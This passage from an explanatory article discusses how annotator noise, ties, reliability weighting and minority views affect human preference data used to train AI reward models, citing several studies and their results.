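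Developers often use extra ratings to decide which pairs to discard. The procedure in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses three annotators per pair and discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. Since two out of three is only 67%, this keeps only unanimous pairs. If each annotator errs independently 20% of the time, 52% of pairs survive and only 1.5% of those are wrong, and each surviving pair takes about six ratings. But the discarded pairs include those on which people really disagree, so the reward model isn't trained on that disagreement.

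### Better questions

A clearer rule can reduce noise before any averaging. *Trespassing the Boundaries* (2017) tested this by having people mark when an action, such as washing a cup, begins and ends in a video. One group knew only the name of the action, and another followed a defined rule for its start and end. The rule made people more consistent for every type of action, but only marginally among crowd workers.

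Guidelines don't guarantee agreement, though. In *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026), annotators had clear guidelines and met weekly to discuss disagreements, but their agreement on how news articles refer to time was still moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.49 in English and 0.59 in German. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which gives annotators a written criterion for each comparison, reports a higher alpha of 0.70. But the project dropped 23% of its samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and 15% because the annotators couldn't agree, which may have raised its alpha.

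For simple judgments, Kahneman recommends replacing intuition with a rule, such as the Apgar score for newborns, which he says removes nearly all the noise among doctors. For complicated ones, he suggests judging each aspect separately and leaving the overall impression until last, so that a good impression of one aspect doesn't affect the others.

Separate scores also show where people disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists assessed comments from reviews of scientific papers. They agreed on whether a comment was correct 86% of the time, and on how significant it was about 60% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.28 for correctness, between the values for the significance of human reviewers' comments (0.34) and AI reviewers' comments (0.22). The kappa for correctness implies that chance alone would produce about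 80% agreement, because the scientists called nearly nine in ten comments correct. They may therefore not have been much better at spotting incorrect comments than at judging significance.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) asks annotators which of two answers is better, whether each one leaks sensitive information or leaves out something relevant, and why. If two annotators agree that an answer leaks an address but disagree about which answer is better, they probably differ in how much they care about privacy. If only one of them noticed the address, the other probably made a mistake. If annotators only chose the better answer, the two cases would look the same.

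Asking annotators to compare answers removes most level noise, and simpler scales can reduce it too. When Kejriwal and colleagues replaced a four-point scale with a true-or-false choice, level noise fell in three of four topics, in one case from 0.16 to 0.05, but pattern noise hardly changed. Developers who need scores can subtract each annotator's average from that annotator's ratings, as long as everyone rated a similar mix of answers.

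*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) shows mathematically that comparisons are worth buying alongside direct labels if they give enough information for their price. For example, a comparison that provides a third as much extra information as a label is worth buying if it costs a fifth as much.

Annotators should also be able to record a tie, since otherwise they have to invent a winner. In MultiPref, 26% of ratings are ties, and *ResponseRank* ignores them. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) keeps ties by using the Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry. With scores a and b and a setting θ that controls how common ties are,

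P(A wins) = e^a / (e^a + θe^b)

P(B wins) = e^b / (e^b + θe^a)

and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With equal scores and θ = 1.5, each answer wins 40% of the time and 20% of comparisons are ties. Many ties are therefore evidence that two answers are about equally good, and ignoring them wastes it.

"No opinion" should be a separate option from "equally good", because someone who can't follow a medical answer can't tell how it compares with the other one. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change dramatically when people can answer "don't know". But hurried annotators may choose "no opinion" to avoid thinking.

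Better questions can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. If the instructions were "choose the answer with more words", annotators would agree almost perfectly and the ratings would be useless. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) objects that projects can raise standard agreement scores by removing people who disagree. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) measures separately whether people agree more on trivial details, such as the exact second an event begins, or on what the event was. Developers can also ask people who haven't seen the instructions whether the resulting ratings seem right. If the ratings often seem wrong to them, higher agreement is no reason to keep the instructions.

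### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each observer's error rates without knowing the right answers. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, the method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each annotator gives each label for each provisional answer. It uses these rates to recalculate the probable answers, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

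Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the other two choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand:

weight for A = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

weight for B = 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

A is four times as likely as B, so the reliable annotator outvotes the other two. The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If most of them share a preference for long answers, the method will rate them as reliable and the one who ignores length as careless. *E³mo-Bench*, which estimates each annotator's reliability separately for different aspects of emotion, warns that a reliability score is a model's estimate and not a measured accuracy.

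*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) applies this approach to human preference data for LLM alignment. The method estimates how often each annotator reports A, B or a tie for each possible true preference. It drops pairs whose most likely true preference is a tie, and gives the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agree.

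They tested the new method on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, with 227 annotators, and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. The baselines used ordinary vote-counting with three methods that train a language model directly on comparisons: direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two variants, SimPO and IPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval without and with the new method.

| Data and model | DPO | SimPO | IPO |
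|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | 35.6 → 38.3 | 60.5 → 63.3 | 42.0 → 42.9 |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 → 52.0 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B | 28.8 → 31.8 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 38.7 → 38.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 → 46.4 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 47.6 → 48.2 |

All twelve scores rose, but the median gain was only 2.4 points. The largest gains were with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had produced very poor results. Training Qwen on HelpSteer2 lowered its score from the initial 49.1, with or without the new method. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, two of the twelve scores fell slightly. Both benchmarks rely on AI judges, so the gains show that an AI judge rated the answers higher.

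Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing better labels. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, the new labels alone raised the win rate from 35.6 to 37.5, and also weighting the pairs by annotator agreement raised it to 38.3. This weighting was mild, giving pairs that split annotators evenly a weight of 0.50 and unanimous pairs 0.88. When Huang and colleagues used the raw agreement score as the weight, which removes evenly split pairs, the win rate fell back to 35.5.

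The method also left fewer pairs for training, because ties were dropped and the share of pairs classified as ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. Simply removing the pairs annotators were least confident about raised the win rate to 36.1, so discarding doubtful pairs may explain part of the improvement.

The reliability scores should be read with caution. Some of the lowest in MultiPref belonged to people who had rated very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each rating's position in the record as if it were a person. They also say their scores allow for the difficulty of the pairs, but the formula has no term for difficulty, so someone who gets hard pairs can look unreliable. GLAD, a later extension of Dawid and Skene's method, accounts for difficulty by multiplying the annotator's ability by the item's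 easiness to predict the chance of a correct label.

### Flips that depend on the answers

Reliability weights need several ratings per pair, which most datasets lack. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, published a method in December 2025 that needs only one. It estimates the flip rate ε for each pair from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the scores that the model implicitly gives them. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability p of being preferred, the training loss is

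loss = −ln((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p))

In ordinary training, a record's effect on the scores is proportional to 1 − p. The new loss multiplies that effect by (1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε). With ε = 0.2, a record that the model expected (p = 0.9) keeps 73% of its effect, and a surprising one (p = 0.1) keeps 23%. At ε = 0.5, the record has no effect, and above that the model learns the opposite of the recorded preference.

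Xu and colleagues compared the method with DPO, SimPO and three methods designed for noisy labels (ROPO, cDPO and rDPO). They used two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, and flipped up to 40% of the labels on purpose. These are the results for a small model, Pythia-1B:

| Dataset and added flips | Accuracy, new method | Accuracy, best baseline | Win rate, new method | Win rate, best baseline |
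|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, none | 73.1% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 67.0% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 70.8% | 54.1% | 69.8% | 67.3% |
| HH_Golden, none | 99.6% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| HH_Golden, 40% | 98.8% | 62.0% | 78.6% | 54.1% |

With 40% flips in UltraFeedback, the method also raised accuracy by 12 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 14 for Mistral-7B over the best baseline.

The artificial flips suited the method unusually well. A formula based on features of the pairs determined which labels to flip, and the method fits a formula of the same type, so it could learn which labels were wrong and reverse them. It couldn't do this with errors unrelated to those features. The win rate hardly changed in the rows without added flips, which are closer to ordinary use. The method also risks circularity, because a label that contradicts the model's current prediction loses most of its influence even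 when the annotator was right.

### How a minority disappears

If 20% of people consistently prefer a different answer, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will share that preference 5.8% of the time. The calculation is the same for random errors made at the same rate, so a majority vote removes consistent minority preferences as effectively as it removes errors.

Reliability weights can further reduce a minority's influence. Suppose a group disagrees with everyone else on half of the questions. A method that assumes one right answer will estimate that the group's members are right 50% of the time, the same as a coin toss, and give their answers no weight on any question. Weights that change over time can have the same effect. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system that updates each annotator's weight according to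 agreement with the consensus. The weight of anyone who agrees more often than not drifts towards the maximum. That is reasonable for deciding whether a product belongs in a price category, but much less so for judging whether a joke is offensive.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods recovered the minority's views less accurately. The paper's method, also called NUTMEG, estimates a separate answer for each group. It recovered most of the minority's views and still detected careless annotators. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method. But the simulation gave each group a single shared opinion, as the method assumes, whereas real groups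 disagree internally. Developers also have to know which groups matter to use the method.

Removing annotators who disagree is a poor way to catch spammers, people who click through without doing the task. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two datasets with known spammers, who made up 15% and 19% of annotators. The filters often removed honest annotators who disagreed instead, and worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always clicks the most common answer can often agree with the majority.

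That person would also pass a repeat test. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) discusses a better check, which is to include questions whose answers are already known. Those answers should be ones that nobody could reasonably dispute, or this check too will penalise people for their opinions.

Developers can also keep all the ratings instead of reducing them to one winner. If 60 people prefer a detailed answer and 40 a brief one, the record shows a 60–40 split, and a model could learn to ask which one the user wants. *PrivacyAlign* includes a reward method that uses each annotator's choices and reasons to score a new answer. However, the record also includes mistakes. If 20% of ratings are accidentally flipped, a unanimous preference looks like an 80–20 split. With only five ratings per pair, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 43 percentage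 points. The distribution is therefore useful mainly when many people rate each item or a model combines evidence from similar items. Someone still has to decide what the AI should do when people disagree.

The table below matches each fault to the remedies.

| Fault | What reduces it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Majority votes, or single ratings on many more pairs | Removing whoever disagrees most |
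| Level difference | Comparisons, or subtracting each annotator's average | Asking the same annotator again |
| Pattern difference | Clearer criteria, or averaging over many annotators | Simpler scales, or correcting each annotator's average |
| Wording | Trying several wordings and averaging over them | More annotators who all read the same wording |
| Order | Showing both orders, or estimating the order effect | More annotators who all see the same order |
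| Length | Tests that vary length but not content, and careful length adjustment | Random order, or more annotators with the same preference |
| Value conflict | Keeping the full distribution or separate answers for each group preserves it; only a decision about whose view applies can settle it | Majority votes and reliability weights, which only hide it |
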